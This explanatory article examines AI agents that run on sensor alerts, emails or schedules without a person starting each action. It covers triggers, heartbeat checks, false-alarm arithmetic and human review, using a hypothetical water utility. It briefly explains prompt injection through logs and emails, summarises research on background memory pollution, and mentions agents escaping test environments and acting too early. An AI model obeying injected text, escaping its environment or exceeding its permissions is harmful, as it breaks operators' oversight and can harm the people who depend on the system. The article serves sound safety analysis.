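# AI agents that act on signals without a person starting each action: risks, controls and levels of autonomy

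## What a signal-triggered agent is and how one runs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the steps toward a goal and carries them out through tool calls to other software. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request ("read pressure sensor 14"), the software executes it, and the result returns to the model as text. Most people know these agents from chat windows, where they act only after someone types a message.

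Some agents start work without a person asking at that moment. A *signal* is data that arrives without a request for action, such as a sensor reading, a log entry, an alert, an incoming email or a clock tick. A *trigger* is the rule or model that determines whether a signal should start the agent, and a *run* is one episode of agent work, from its start to its last action. A *signal-triggered agent* is an AI agent whose runs start from triggers and not from a person's request for that run. A *chat-initiated agent* starts work when a person sends it a request. The same software can do both, so the distinction applies more to runs than to products. People still write the instructions, connect the tools and choose the triggers for a signal-triggered run, perhaps months earlier.

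A hypothetical water utility has an agent that is allowed to change pump speeds or close a valve (all numbers are illustrative). At 3 a.m., when few taps are open and pressure should be high, the pressure in one district falls from 4.2 to 2.9 bar within a few minutes. The cause could be a burst main, a failed pump, a fire crew using a hydrant or a faulty sensor, and an action that helps with one cause can do harm with another. Speeding up the pumps helps if a pump has failed, but pushes more water out of the break if a main has burst. Closing a valve stops the leak from a burst main but also cuts off everyone behind it, including any fire crew.

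In the chat-initiated version, the duty engineer sees the alarm, opens a chat window and types a question about the north district. She has already judged that the alarm deserves attention and that the agent is the right tool, and she is awake to read the answer. In the signal-triggered version, a trigger replaces those two judgements, and there may be no one awake to read the answer.

### The steps of a run

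The utility's pumps and valves, and the computers that run them, are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. In ordinary computer systems, the equivalent of the pressure gauge is *telemetry*, the logs, metrics and traces that show a system's state. Logs are text records of single events, metrics are measurements over time such as processor load, and traces follow one request through several services. Agents that look after computer systems work from telemetry. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security study of such agents by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, divides their working cycle into activation, analysis and a submitted solution. The water agent goes through the same cycle, though it helps to divide it into smaller steps.

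Pressure readings arrive at the utility all night, and the trigger picks out the few that should start the agent. The trigger might be a rule that pressure has stayed below 3.0 bar for three minutes. Pasquini and colleagues describe how monitoring tools for computer systems raise alerts in much the same way, using either a defined rule (such as too many "page not found" errors within a time window) or a statistical anomaly detector.

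Once the trigger fires, software has to assemble the model's input. A language model knows the current state of the pipe network only from the text it is given, so somebody has to decide in advance what that text contains. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the trigger sends the agent a *payload*, which is structured data or plain text about the event. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that the payload can add instructions for that kind of event to the agent's general instructions, and warns that a conflict between the two can produce errors or unexpected results. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that people reach through messaging apps, assembles more. According to its *Agent loop*, the model gets a base prompt, descriptions of its skills, background files from the agent's workspace and any settings for the particular run. The water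 agent would need at least the alert, its standing instructions, a map of valves and the last few hours of readings.

The agent receives the payload as a message, in the place where a user's message would otherwise go. An alert and an engineer's typed question can therefore reach the model in much the same form. If the agent should treat them differently, its builder has to state the difference in the input.

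The model then alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It writes out possible causes, requests more data, reads the results, and repeats. The water agent might check the neighbouring sensors, then the pump status, then the list of tonight's maintenance jobs. In computer operations, the agent queries the monitoring tools over several rounds, and Pasquini and colleagues note that it often also has direct command-line access to the machines. OpenClaw checks the arguments of each tool call against a fixed format before executing it. Such a check would catch a malformed valve number but not a well-formed number for the wrong valve.

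The model uses tool calls both to read a sensor and to close a valve; only the equipment that receives the call differs. This is why builders put *action limits* outside the model, in software or hardware that bounds what the agent may do, such as a pump controller that refuses any speed above 90 percent. They also need a *safe state*, the condition the system returns to when its automation fails or someone stops it. For the utility, that might be a fixed night-time pump speed. Some agents leave the final action to a person. Pasquini and colleagues describe one mode in which the agent hands its diagnosis to an engineer, who carries out the repair, and a fully autonomous mode in which the agent or a companion agent also does the repair.

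The run leaves a record. Copilot Studio has an activity page with a step-by-step history of triggers and reactions. OpenClaw keeps a transcript and a separate audit ledger, which records the start and end of tool calls and their result codes but not prompts, arguments or results. An investigator could learn from such a ledger that a command to a valve went through, but would need the transcript to find out which valve it was and what reasoning led to the command.

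The last step is notifying a person. A signal-triggered run has no user waiting for a reply, as a chat does, so the builder has to decide which runs warrant a message, whom the agent tells, and over which channel.

### Three ways to start a run

The most direct way to start an agent is with an alert triggered by a rule. The DevOps Agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, investigates faults in customers' software this way. InfoQ (2026), reporting on its general release, quotes a description saying that an alarm from any of several monitoring products starts the agent "immediately without human prompting". According to AWS, the agent responds within seconds and first decides whether the alarm needs its own investigation or belongs to one already open. In AWS's launch demonstration, a deliberately broken function produced errors until the alarm on its error count went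 off. The presenter then clicked a button to start the investigation, but pointed out that customers can have such alerts start it automatically.

A run can also begin with an incoming ticket or message. Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a training module, has learners build a trigger that activates when a new email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox. Here the boundary with chat gets thin, since a person did write something. But the sender of an email may have no idea that an agent exists, and may be a stranger to the organisation that operates it. The sender wrote to a company, and a trigger turned the email into a run. (If someone addresses the agent by name in a chat channel and asks for help, that is a chat-initiated run, whatever the software calls it.)

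The remaining way to start an agent is on a fixed schedule. Copilot Studio offers a recurrence trigger for this. In Microsoft's example, a trigger set to ten minutes sends the agent a message every ten minutes, and each message counts toward the customer's bill. Unlike an alert or an email, a scheduled trigger gives the agent no new information, so the agent has to check whether anything is wrong, and most of the time there is presumably nothing to find.

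Products increasingly offer all of these triggers. OpenClaw's *Automation* lists timed jobs, web requests from outside services and new email as ways to start the same agent. OpenClaw accepts email only from approved senders and reads it in a session separate from the main conversation.

### Ambient agents and heartbeats

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, calls signal-triggered agents "ambient agents". Its chief executive, Harrison Chase (2025), defined them in *Introducing ambient agents*, published that January, as agents that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", possibly on several events at once. He set two conditions: human messages should not be the only thing that starts the agent, and many agents should be able to work at the same time. He argued that chat agents are limited by their users' attention, because a chat agent does nothing until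 its user opens a window and types, and a user can hold only about one such conversation at a time. In *LIVE*, Sequoia Capital's recording of one of his talks, Chase adds that people leave a chat that takes too long, so a chat agent has time for only a tool call or two, while an agent in the background has time for dozens, with planning steps in between.

Chase was equally firm that ambient does not mean fully autonomous, and he described three patterns of human contact, with his own email assistant as the example:

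- Notify: the agent flags something and takes no action. The assistant points out a document that awaits a signature, because it cannot sign.
- Question: the agent lacks a fact and asks for it. The assistant asks whether its user wants to attend a conference.
- Review: the agent prepares an action and waits. The assistant drafts a reply, and the user approves it, edits it or sends it back with comments.

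All three carry over to the water utility, though they fit less well there. The agent could wake the engineer and do nothing else, ask her whether a crew is flushing hydrants tonight, or prepare the valve closure and wait for her approval. LangChain's software saves the agent's state between steps so that it can pause, and in the talk Chase speaks of waiting "a second, a day, an hour". A day's wait is fine for a draft email but too long for a burst main, so someone has to decide beforehand what the agent does if the engineer doesn't answer.

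The patterns also show that whether a run starts without a request is separate from how much the agent may do in it without approval, though "autonomous" is often used for both. *Levels of autonomy*, the steps on a scale that divides work and authority between a person and a machine, mostly concern how much the agent may do without approval. For example, an agent that starts itself every half hour and can only send notifications is signal-triggered but has very little authority.

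The *heartbeat* of OpenClaw and its relatives is the simplest example of a schedule. In its original form, which OpenClaw documents, a timer fires every 30 minutes by default and sends the model a fixed prompt as if it were a user's message, with instructions to read a short checklist file, follow it strictly, and reply with a set acknowledgement phrase if nothing needs attention. When that phrase starts or ends the reply, the software removes it and discards the rest if it is 300 characters or shorter. If the checklist is empty, the software skips the run to save money. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

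The user therefore sees nothing when the agent finds nothing to report. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who examined the January 2026 version in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, point out that the chat window also hides the heartbeat prompt and every tool call the agent makes during the heartbeat. By default, the heartbeat shares a session with the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads in the background, such as an email or a news feed, stays in the context it later uses to answer the user and may pass into long-term memory.

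OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes a tool that converts each heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job with its own prompt, settings and run history. The behaviour remains, because first-time setup creates a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation, waits until the agent is idle, and sends no message when it has nothing to report.

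### What a language model adds to older automation

Machines have long acted without a person starting each action. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when they cross set limits. A programmable controller, the small industrial computer found in most pumping stations, repeatedly reads its inputs, executes its program and sets its outputs. In each case, an engineer has specified in advance every step from reading to action.

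For the utility, such a rule might raise pump speed to 90 percent if pressure stays below 3.0 bar for three minutes. The rule is fast, cheap to run and predictable, and it is better than a language model when a single reading is enough to decide what to do. But raising pump speed is right for a failed pump and wrong for a burst main, and the rule cannot tell which has happened unless someone adds the necessary sensors and conditions.

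A language model can read free text. If the maintenance list has a note that a crew is flushing hydrants on Mill Road from two to four, the agent can connect the note with the pressure drop. A controller can't do this unless an engineer has coded that input. The same ability exposes the agent to *prompt injection*, in which text placed in its input makes it follow instructions from someone other than its operator. This can happen because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and outsiders write some of it. For example, web servers routinely copy parts of visitors' requests into their logs, which an agent may then read.

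A signal-triggered agent also chooses among many actions, with no rule that ties each reading to one of them. The builder determines how wide the choice is. In Copilot Studio, the agent selects from actions that its author has defined and, according to Microsoft, does not create new ones on the spot. An agent with command-line access can compose any command the machine accepts. The water agent has a fairly narrow range of actions, involving its pumps and valves, but it can still combine and sequence them in far more ways than anyone will have written out beforehand. It is sensible to keep the old controller between the agent and the pumps. The agent then proposes a pump speed, and the controller rejects values outside its limits and otherwise holds the pump at the proposed speed.

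Finally, a language model can respond differently to the same input. It normally draws each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same alert can lead to a closed valve in one run and a question to the engineer in another. Operators can reduce the randomness, but small numerical differences in the computation may still change the output when two words are almost equally likely. The input is also seldom the same twice, because it includes earlier conversation, saved notes and fresh tool results. An engineer can check a controller's program by going through its branches, but with the agent she has to replay the 3 a.m. alert many times to estimate how often it takes each action.

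## What changes when no person starts the action

When the duty engineer types her question about the north district, she says what she wants to know, is logged in under her own name, knows what else is happening that night, and reads the answer. All of this comes with asking the question, though nobody designed it as a safety measure. When a trigger starts the run instead, the builder has to provide each of these things another way or do without it.

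### What a person supplies by starting a run

A request normally includes a purpose. If the engineer asks how to keep the hospital supplied until morning, her question tells the agent what counts as success. A trigger supplies only a condition, such as three minutes below 3.0 bar, so the agent has to take its goal from standing instructions that someone wrote to cover every such night. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys agents that listen to people's conversations and help unasked. Such an agent has to infer what people want without being able to ask them, which the paper describes as harder than helping in a chat. *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant driven by sensor data and, based on a user study with 20 participants, recommends that such systems distinguish genuine interest from incidental cues. For example, someone who walks past a shelf of headphones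 may not want a price comparison.

Typed requests can be vague too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how people use its Claude models, reports that 13 percent of the times the coding agent Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But those users were there to answer.

A request is also evidence that someone with authority wants the work done. The engineer's login links her question to someone the utility employs to look after pumps. A pressure reading can be genuine without being anyone's request. Incoming text may come from a sender whom *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a security paper on always-on agents, calls "untrusted-but-admitted". The owner has connected the inbox or group chat to the agent but does not personally trust everyone who writes there.

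The engineer may also remember something that no database records, such as that a contractor replaced the gauge on Tuesday and it has read low ever since. Anthropic found that when people interrupted Claude Code, their most common reason (32 percent) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. A signal-triggered agent depends more on stored information, which goes out of date. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, gives the example of a saved credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. A person who starts a run has at least a chance to notice that an earlier arrangement no longer applies.

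People are also slow, which is partly an advantage here. One burst water main may set off ten alarms, but the engineer will ask only one question about them. She also decides when to ask, and when current models make that decision themselves, they tend to act too early. *HALO* (2026) evaluated ten models as proactive agents, which offer help unasked. In 61 percent of the 3,575 responses rejected as unacceptable, the agent had acted too early or done too much. That share ranged from 44 to 80 percent across models. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late.

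The engineer sees the result as well. If the agent proposes to close the wrong valve, or closes it and the pressure falls further, she can object. This matters more for actions than for text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can hold back a harmful sentence but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. If nobody is watching, a wrong valve closure may go unnoticed until a customer has no water.

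Finally, when a person starts an action, someone is accountable for it. In the chat-initiated case, the record shows that the engineer asked for help with the north district at 3:04 and approved the closure. In the signal-triggered case, one colleague wrote the trigger in March, a contractor connected the valve controls, a supplier provided the model, and a manager signed off on the project, but none of them decided to close this valve tonight. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists who is liable for agents' actions as an unsettled governance question. An organisation can name an owner for each trigger, but that person is accountable for the rule rather than the individual action, and usually learns of the action afterwards.

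### How exposure grows with the number of runs

The loss of human pace and of a witness can do harm even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before. A simple product shows how:

*expected uncaught wrong actions per day = signals per day × share of signals that start a run × share of runs with a wrong action × share of wrong actions not caught*

"Caught" here means that a person or a safeguard stops or reverses the action before it does harm. The formula allows at most one wrong action per run. All numbers in the table are illustrative. In both cases, the utility receives 400 alerts a day and uses the same model, which makes errors in 2 percent of runs. The engineer consults the agent about one alert in twenty and catches most of its errors. The trigger starts the agent for every second alert, and automatic checks catch a fifth of the errors.

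| Illustrative quantity | Chat-initiated | Signal-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Signals per day | 400 | 400 |
| Share that start a run | 5% | 50% |
| Runs per day | 20 | 200 |
| Share of runs with a wrong action | 2% | 2% |
| Share of wrong actions not caught | 20% | 80% |
| Expected uncaught wrong actions per day | 0.08 | 3.2 |

The chat-initiated agent produces one uncaught wrong action about every twelve days, and the signal-triggered agent produces more than three a day. This fortyfold difference arises because the signal-triggered agent runs ten times as often and, with no person watching, its wrong actions are four times as likely to go uncaught. The model contributes nothing to the difference, so a supplier who reports only the error rate per run leaves out both factors.

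The product is a count of actions and doesn't reflect how serious each one is. Three wrong valve closures a day would end a project that could tolerate three unnecessary notifications a day. The product is also only an average. If one faulty gauge feeds a hundred runs, the expected number of errors may stay the same, but they arrive together in one night, which is usually harder to deal with than the same number spread over a month.

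### Few studies compare the two modes

The table assumes that runs started by a signal go wrong as often as runs started by a chat request. There is very little published work on whether this is true. An experiment could test it by giving one agent the same tasks and permissions in every run, starting half the runs by request and half by signal, and counting the wrong actions in each half. No prominent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

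One related experiment measured a different quantity, how often an agent activates. Zhu, Osgood and Callison-Burch (2025), cited in Zhu and Callison-Burch's survey, found that an agent that people had to call activated one-fifth as often as one that was always listening. This result concerns the second factor in the formula and agrees in direction with the table, but it doesn't show how many of the activations were mistakes. Zhu and Callison-Burch also warn that people may fail to call the agent when it would have helped.

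In their heartbeat study, Zhang and colleagues argue that when a user asks for a search, the answer probably comes with a reference the user can inspect, whereas text the agent reads in the background can lose its source before the user hears of it. But in their experiments the false information always reaches the agent through the heartbeat. Without matching runs in which a user asked for the same material, the effect of the heartbeat can't be separated from the model's general tendency to accept false information.

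The error rates may not be equal. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models 400 harmful tasks, either at the very start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Every model was least safe at the start. The share of harmful tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handled safely rose from 6 to 58 percent after 20 ordinary tasks, while Gemma4-26B, which began at 83 percent, gained only 9 points. An agent that opens a new session for each alert handles every alert at the start of a session. This result does not by itself establish a higher error rate for such agents, because the harmful tasks were user requests, not misleading signals, and a person's first question in a new chat has the same disadvantage. Keeping one long session for all alerts might help, but it would let each alert's contents influence the next run.

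Researchers could already make a proper comparison using *ARE* (2025), a simulated environment for testing agents. It has a setting that controls whether agents are notified only of user messages, also of emails and calendar events, or of everything. Researchers could run the same tasks with notifications for user messages only, then for everything, and compare the damage.

Safety research has mostly not classified agents by who or what starts their actions. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) grades risk by what an agent can do, such as remember, plan and use tools. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) criticises earlier surveys of proactive systems for naming evaluation as an open problem without supplying a protocol for it. Suppliers do not fill this gap either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues,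 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 13 of them platforms for automating business tasks, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. The index lists background execution and event triggers among the things that make browser agents riskier, but it relies on public documents and involved no independent testing.

In the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, people had started the evaluations. The incidents are evidence of what capable agents may do once they are running, but they cannot be used to measure what a signal trigger adds.

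### Four objections

There is little direct evidence for the distinction between chat-initiated and signal-triggered agents, so it has to rest on argument, and there are good arguments against it. One is that a chat-initiated agent can also work for hours while its user is asleep or at lunch. The formula doesn't account for this, because it counts a four-hour run as one run even though it offers many more chances for a wrong action than a short one. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, and long runs are probably more common by now. Three hours into such a run, nobody is watching, the agent isn't held to a human pace, and the user's knowledge of the situation is three hours old. There is still a record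 of who started the run and why, but the run gradually loses its other advantages over a signal-triggered one.

In a sense, a person does start a signal-triggered agent, by writing its trigger in advance. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that a purely rule-based agent can act only in situations someone considered beforehand, so whoever set a thermostat's rule also started its actions. The person who writes a trigger for a language-model agent has approved a start but not the action, which the model chooses later from facts she never saw. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly suggest that agents which merely execute predefined workflows may need little oversight, and agents that act independently much more. A person therefore starts the action only to the extent that the builder has fixed the steps after the trigger. The person who wrote the water agent's trigger supplies a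 general purpose and some accountability, but she knows nothing about the gauge that went wrong on Tuesday.

A more cynical objection is that people approve actions without looking, so removing them loses little. Usage data from Anthropic give this some support. New Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for beginners. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If approval fatigue made the engineer as poor a check as the automatic ones, the uncaught share in the first column of the table would rise from 20 to 80 percent, and the result from 0.08 to 0.32 a day. The signal-triggered agent's result of 3.2 a day would still be ten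 times as high, because even a careless person starts far fewer runs.

The strongest objection to the distinction is that an agent with a narrow trigger is easier to test. Open chat accepts any request in any wording, so testers cannot cover every case. A trigger that fires only on low pressure in one district produces a narrow range of inputs, and the utility can replay every such alert from the past two years before the agent touches a valve. A narrow signal-triggered agent may well have a lower error rate than a general chat assistant. If the trigger starts the agent for 5 percent of alerts and testing has halved the error rate to 1 percent, the expected number of uncaught errors falls to 0.16 a day, even if 80 percent of errors go uncaught. That is twice the chat-initiated figure and a twentieth of the earlier signal-triggered one. The advantage shrinks when the agent reads free text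 during the run, since a narrow trigger does not limit what a stranger can write in an email.

Anthropic's data also suggest that self-starting agents currently do mostly harmless work. The company had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated health checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while monitoring email for urgent business messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These are a model's ratings of single calls, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations. Still, they fit the common-sense view that how bad an error can be depends mainly on the agent's permissions, and much less on who started the action.

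Given these objections, the loss of a witness and the loss of accountability both look like matters of degree. Two other differences hold up better. No person has judged that this particular event calls for action, and the number of runs is no longer limited by how many requests people have time to make. A builder can reduce the effects of both with a narrow trigger and a cap on runs, but must add these limits deliberately.

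### The case for acting without a person

Waiting for a person can cause damage too. A short circuit on a power line can wreck equipment before an operator can read the alarm, which is why power lines have protective relays. The burst main does damage more slowly, but it keeps leaking overnight. If it loses 100 litres a second and the engineer needs twenty minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alarm, 120,000 litres will have run into the street before she acts (illustrative numbers again). An agent that closed the right valve after two minutes would have prevented 90% of that loss.

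The choice can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *q* the chance that the engineer's would be, *H* the harm from a wrong action, and *D* the average damage done while waiting for her. Acting at once costs *pH* on average, and waiting costs *D* + *qH*. Acting without her is better when

*D* > (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

As an illustration, if the chance of a wrong closure is 10 percent for the agent and 2 percent for the engineer, and a wrong closure costs €100,000, the right-hand side is €8,000. If a night's delay typically does €20,000 of damage, the agent should act. If it does €3,000, the agent should wake the engineer and wait. A reversible action has a small *H*, so a much smaller advantage in speed is enough to justify the agent taking it.

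Studies of proactive agents find missed help as well as interference, though less often. *HALO* counts some responses that came too late or did too little, and more that came too early or did too much. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of an agent that checks in with people about their daily plans, describes a general trade-off in which an agent that only responds leaves its users more control but can do less for them, while one that takes the initiative can seem intrusive to them.

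An agent built on a language model is suited to faults that do serious damage within minutes or a few hours and that no single reading can identify, such as the burst main. It is too slow for the short circuit and unnecessary for a small leak that can wait until morning. Even with a burst main, the utility might reasonably let the agent close a valve on a side street by itself but leave decisions about the main that feeds the hospital to the engineer.

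## Turning a signal into a trigger: false alarms, missed events and duplicates

The trigger replaces the duty engineer's judgement that an event deserves attention. It can raise a false alarm, starting a run when nothing has happened, or miss an event, leaving the agent idle while water runs into the street. Someone can cause either error by forging a signal, but worn gauges, dropped connections and added demand from a new housing estate also cause them.

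### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a threshold, such as starting the agent when pressure in the north district falls below 3.0 bar. (All numbers for the water utility remain illustrative.) If the gauge's readings drift down by 0.02 bar a month, an ordinary busy evening at 3.2 bar will set off a false alarm within a year. If they drift up, the agent can miss a real burst. Even with an accurate gauge, the threshold becomes wrong when conditions change, such as when a new housing estate lowers the pressure every evening.

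A pressure reading that hovers around 3.0 bar can fire the trigger repeatedly, starting a new run each time. Engineers call this flapping or chattering, and the usual remedy is to set separate on and off thresholds. For example, a trigger that fires below 3.0 bar can't fire again until pressure has recovered to 3.3 bar. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, proves that such a gap guarantees a minimum time between runs if the signal's change per step is limited. If pressure changes by at most 0.1 bar a minute, the 0.3 bar gap keeps runs at least three minutes apart. A burst main may change the pressure faster than the limit assumes, since in Wang's data on aircraft engines the occasional large jumps came at the onset of faults.

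A time window makes the trigger wait until the condition has lasted for a set time. In Prometheus, a widely used monitoring tool, *alerting rules* can include a persistence time, for example ten minutes, during which the condition must hold at every check before the alert fires. Grafana's *alert rule evaluation* has the same feature, called a "pending period". This stops momentary dips from setting off the alert, but it also delays alerts about real events. If the burst main loses 100 litres a second, 18,000 litres escape during a three-minute wait.

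Windows can also add up small deviations that never cross a threshold. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which updates a running total *S* with each reading:

*S* (new) = max(0, *S* (old) + expected pressure − measured pressure − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.04 bar, a district that reads 0.1 bar low in every window adds 0.06 to the total each time and reaches an alarm level of 0.6 after ten windows. This is a good way to find a slow leak, but a gauge that has drifted 0.1 bar low produces the same total.

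An anomaly score measures how far a reading departs from what a statistical model has learned to expect, say for a Tuesday at 3 a.m. in winter. Wang compared several such scores as triggers for a language model, using NASA's simulated records of failing jet engines. To keep missed critical events below 5 percent, the plain anomaly score had to trigger the language model at 6.2 percent of time steps, compared with 25 percent for a score that added the statistical model's uncertainty. Calls at fixed intervals or at random, at 5 percent of time steps, caught almost no critical events. The weakness of an anomaly score is that what counts as normal changes. A detector that keeps retraining on recent data will adjust to demand from a new housing estate, but it may also learn to treat a slow leak as normal.

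The remaining option is to let a language model judge the signals. This is expensive, so builders tend to run cheaper checks first. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes a database maintenance agent that applies fixed rules every 30 seconds, uses a language model to analyse the measurements every five minutes, and runs a deeper diagnosis only on demand. A model can also underrate a real alarm. Wang collected 1,600 diagnoses from two language models, and 113 of them scored poorly for their use of evidence. In 99 of those, the model had rated the severity low or medium although the anomaly score was high. Wang recommends escalating automatically whenever the rating and the score disagree in this way.

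*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a text trigger that compares the meaning of incoming messages with stored examples. It misfired on the software's own automatic notices because they contained words such as "timeout". Filtering out those notices cut false alerts by an estimated 80 percent, though only in the developers' own sessions. Rules that match fixed text can break when a software update rewords a log entry. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for network and computer operations, lists such changes among the problems of real log data, along with missing events and unclear labels.

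### Missing, stale and repeated events

A rule that fires below 3.0 bar does nothing when there is no reading. In a user forum thread, *what to do about flapping alerts?*, a Prometheus user describes machines with unreliable connections. When a machine disconnects, its alert clears, and when it reconnects, the alert fires again as a new notification. With an agent attached, each notification could start another run, and the false all-clear in between might lead the agent to reopen a valve. Prometheus can keep an alert active for a set time after its condition ends, but the user objects that this would delay the clearing of every alert, including those engineers have really resolved. It seems better to add a separate trigger that notifies a person when a gauge has sent nothing for five minutes.

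Old data can be worse than none, because an agent may treat it as current. A faulty transmitter may repeat its last good value for hours. An alert sent at 3 a.m. but delayed until 7 a.m. by a network outage describes a situation that is long over. If the clocks are accurate, a system can catch old data by recording when each reading was taken and giving it an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes for a pressure alert. Expired alerts should still go to a log or a person, since a batch of them is good evidence of an outage.

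Data can also go stale while the model is thinking. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) deals with this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A separate watcher model estimates the probability that something relevant has changed. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold while the agent is reasoning, the software cancels that step and restarts it from the new screen. It also checks that the target is still valid just before each action. The water agent could likewise read the pressure again just before it sends the valve command.

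Events that travel by different routes may arrive out of order, so that "pressure restored" comes in before "pressure low". Sequence numbers let the software sort them. A simpler rule is to take a fresh reading whenever an event arrives and act on that reading, not on the event itself.

Duplicates occur when a message arrives but its confirmation is lost, so the sender sends the message again. Many messaging systems accept this because the alternative is to lose messages. A repeated notification is a nuisance, but a repeated command to "raise pump speed by 10 points" raises the speed by 20. The standard defence is to give each event an identifier and ignore any event whose identifier has already led to an action.

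If the software records an event's identifier before acting and crashes in between, it never acts on the event. If it records the identifier after acting, a crash in between makes it act twice. It is safer to send the identifier with the command, so that the pump controller can reject a repeat, and to use commands such as "set speed to 80 percent" that do no harm when they arrive twice. When a language model chooses the action, the software has to compare event identifiers rather than commands, because a second run on the same alert may choose a different action, such as closing valve 15 instead of valve 14, which would not look like a repeat.

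Identifiers don't help when one burst sets off three gauges, each with its own alert. A person or system has to work out that the three alerts have the same cause, which can be hard. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three running web applications with several faults active at once. Depending on the application, 39 to 76 percent of alerts were compatible with more than one of the active faults.

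### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Even with perfect data delivery, an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the utility checks for faults in ten-minute windows, and 1 window in 1,000 contains one, which is roughly one fault a week. The trigger fires in 99 percent of the windows with a fault and in 1 percent of those without. In 100,000 windows there are 100 faults, and the trigger catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 windows produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 percent, are real.

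In general, if *f* is the share of windows with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *df* / (*df* + *a*(1 − *f*)).

Perfect detection would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but halving the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent would raise it from 9 to about 17 percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins to computers, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. People who get too many false alarms start to ignore them, but a signal-triggered agent will respond to the thousandth as it did to the first, each time with an input indicating that something is wrong.

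Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what the alarm sets off. It can be enough to start an investigation but is far too low to close a valve. In the earlier example, a wrong valve closure cost €100,000 and a night's delay did €20,000 of damage. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, closing the valve at once pays only if *p* × 20,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 100,000, so *p* must exceed 83 percent. A run that only reads sensors might cost €5 if there is no fault, so even a 1 percent chance would justify it.

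*PRISM* (2026) sets the threshold for offering help based on the user's estimated need and on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits its assistant into an observing part, which can only read, wait or propose something, and an executing part, which starts after the user accepts the proposal.

Theoretical guarantees are also weaker when faults are rare. Wang proves a bound for triggers that fire when the estimated probability of a critical event passes a threshold. The share of critical events missed is at most the sum of the threshold and the largest estimation error, divided by the rate at which critical events occur. If 1 window in 1,000 contains a fault, guaranteeing that no more than a tenth of faults are missed requires the threshold and the largest error to add up to no more than 1 in 10,000.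 It is hard to see how a utility could show that its estimates are that accurate.

### Voting, and what a shared cause does to it

More sensors can do what a slightly better sensor can't. Suppose the utility installs three gauges, each as good as the single trigger above, and starts the agent only when at least two agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or more give a false alarm in the same window is

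3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 30 false alarms in 100,000 windows where there used to be 999. Detection improves slightly too, to 99.97 percent. About 77 percent of alarms are now real.

The gain depends on the gauges' errors being independent. If all three gauges send their readings through one network feed, a fault in that feed can make them all read low together and produce a unanimous false alarm. The table keeps each gauge's false alarm rate at 1 percent and varies only the share that comes from the shared feed.

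| Illustrative trigger | Real alarms per 100,000 windows | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two of three, independent errors | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Two of three, a tenth of false alarms from the shared feed | 100 | 124 | 45% |
| Two of three, all false alarms from the shared feed | 100 | 999 | 9% |

A tenth is enough to undo much of the improvement. Shared causes can also hide faults, as when the feed freezes and all three gauges go on showing last evening's healthy pressure. A shared calibration mistake, power supply or software update can have these effects, so three identical gauges from one supplier may give less protection than they seem to.

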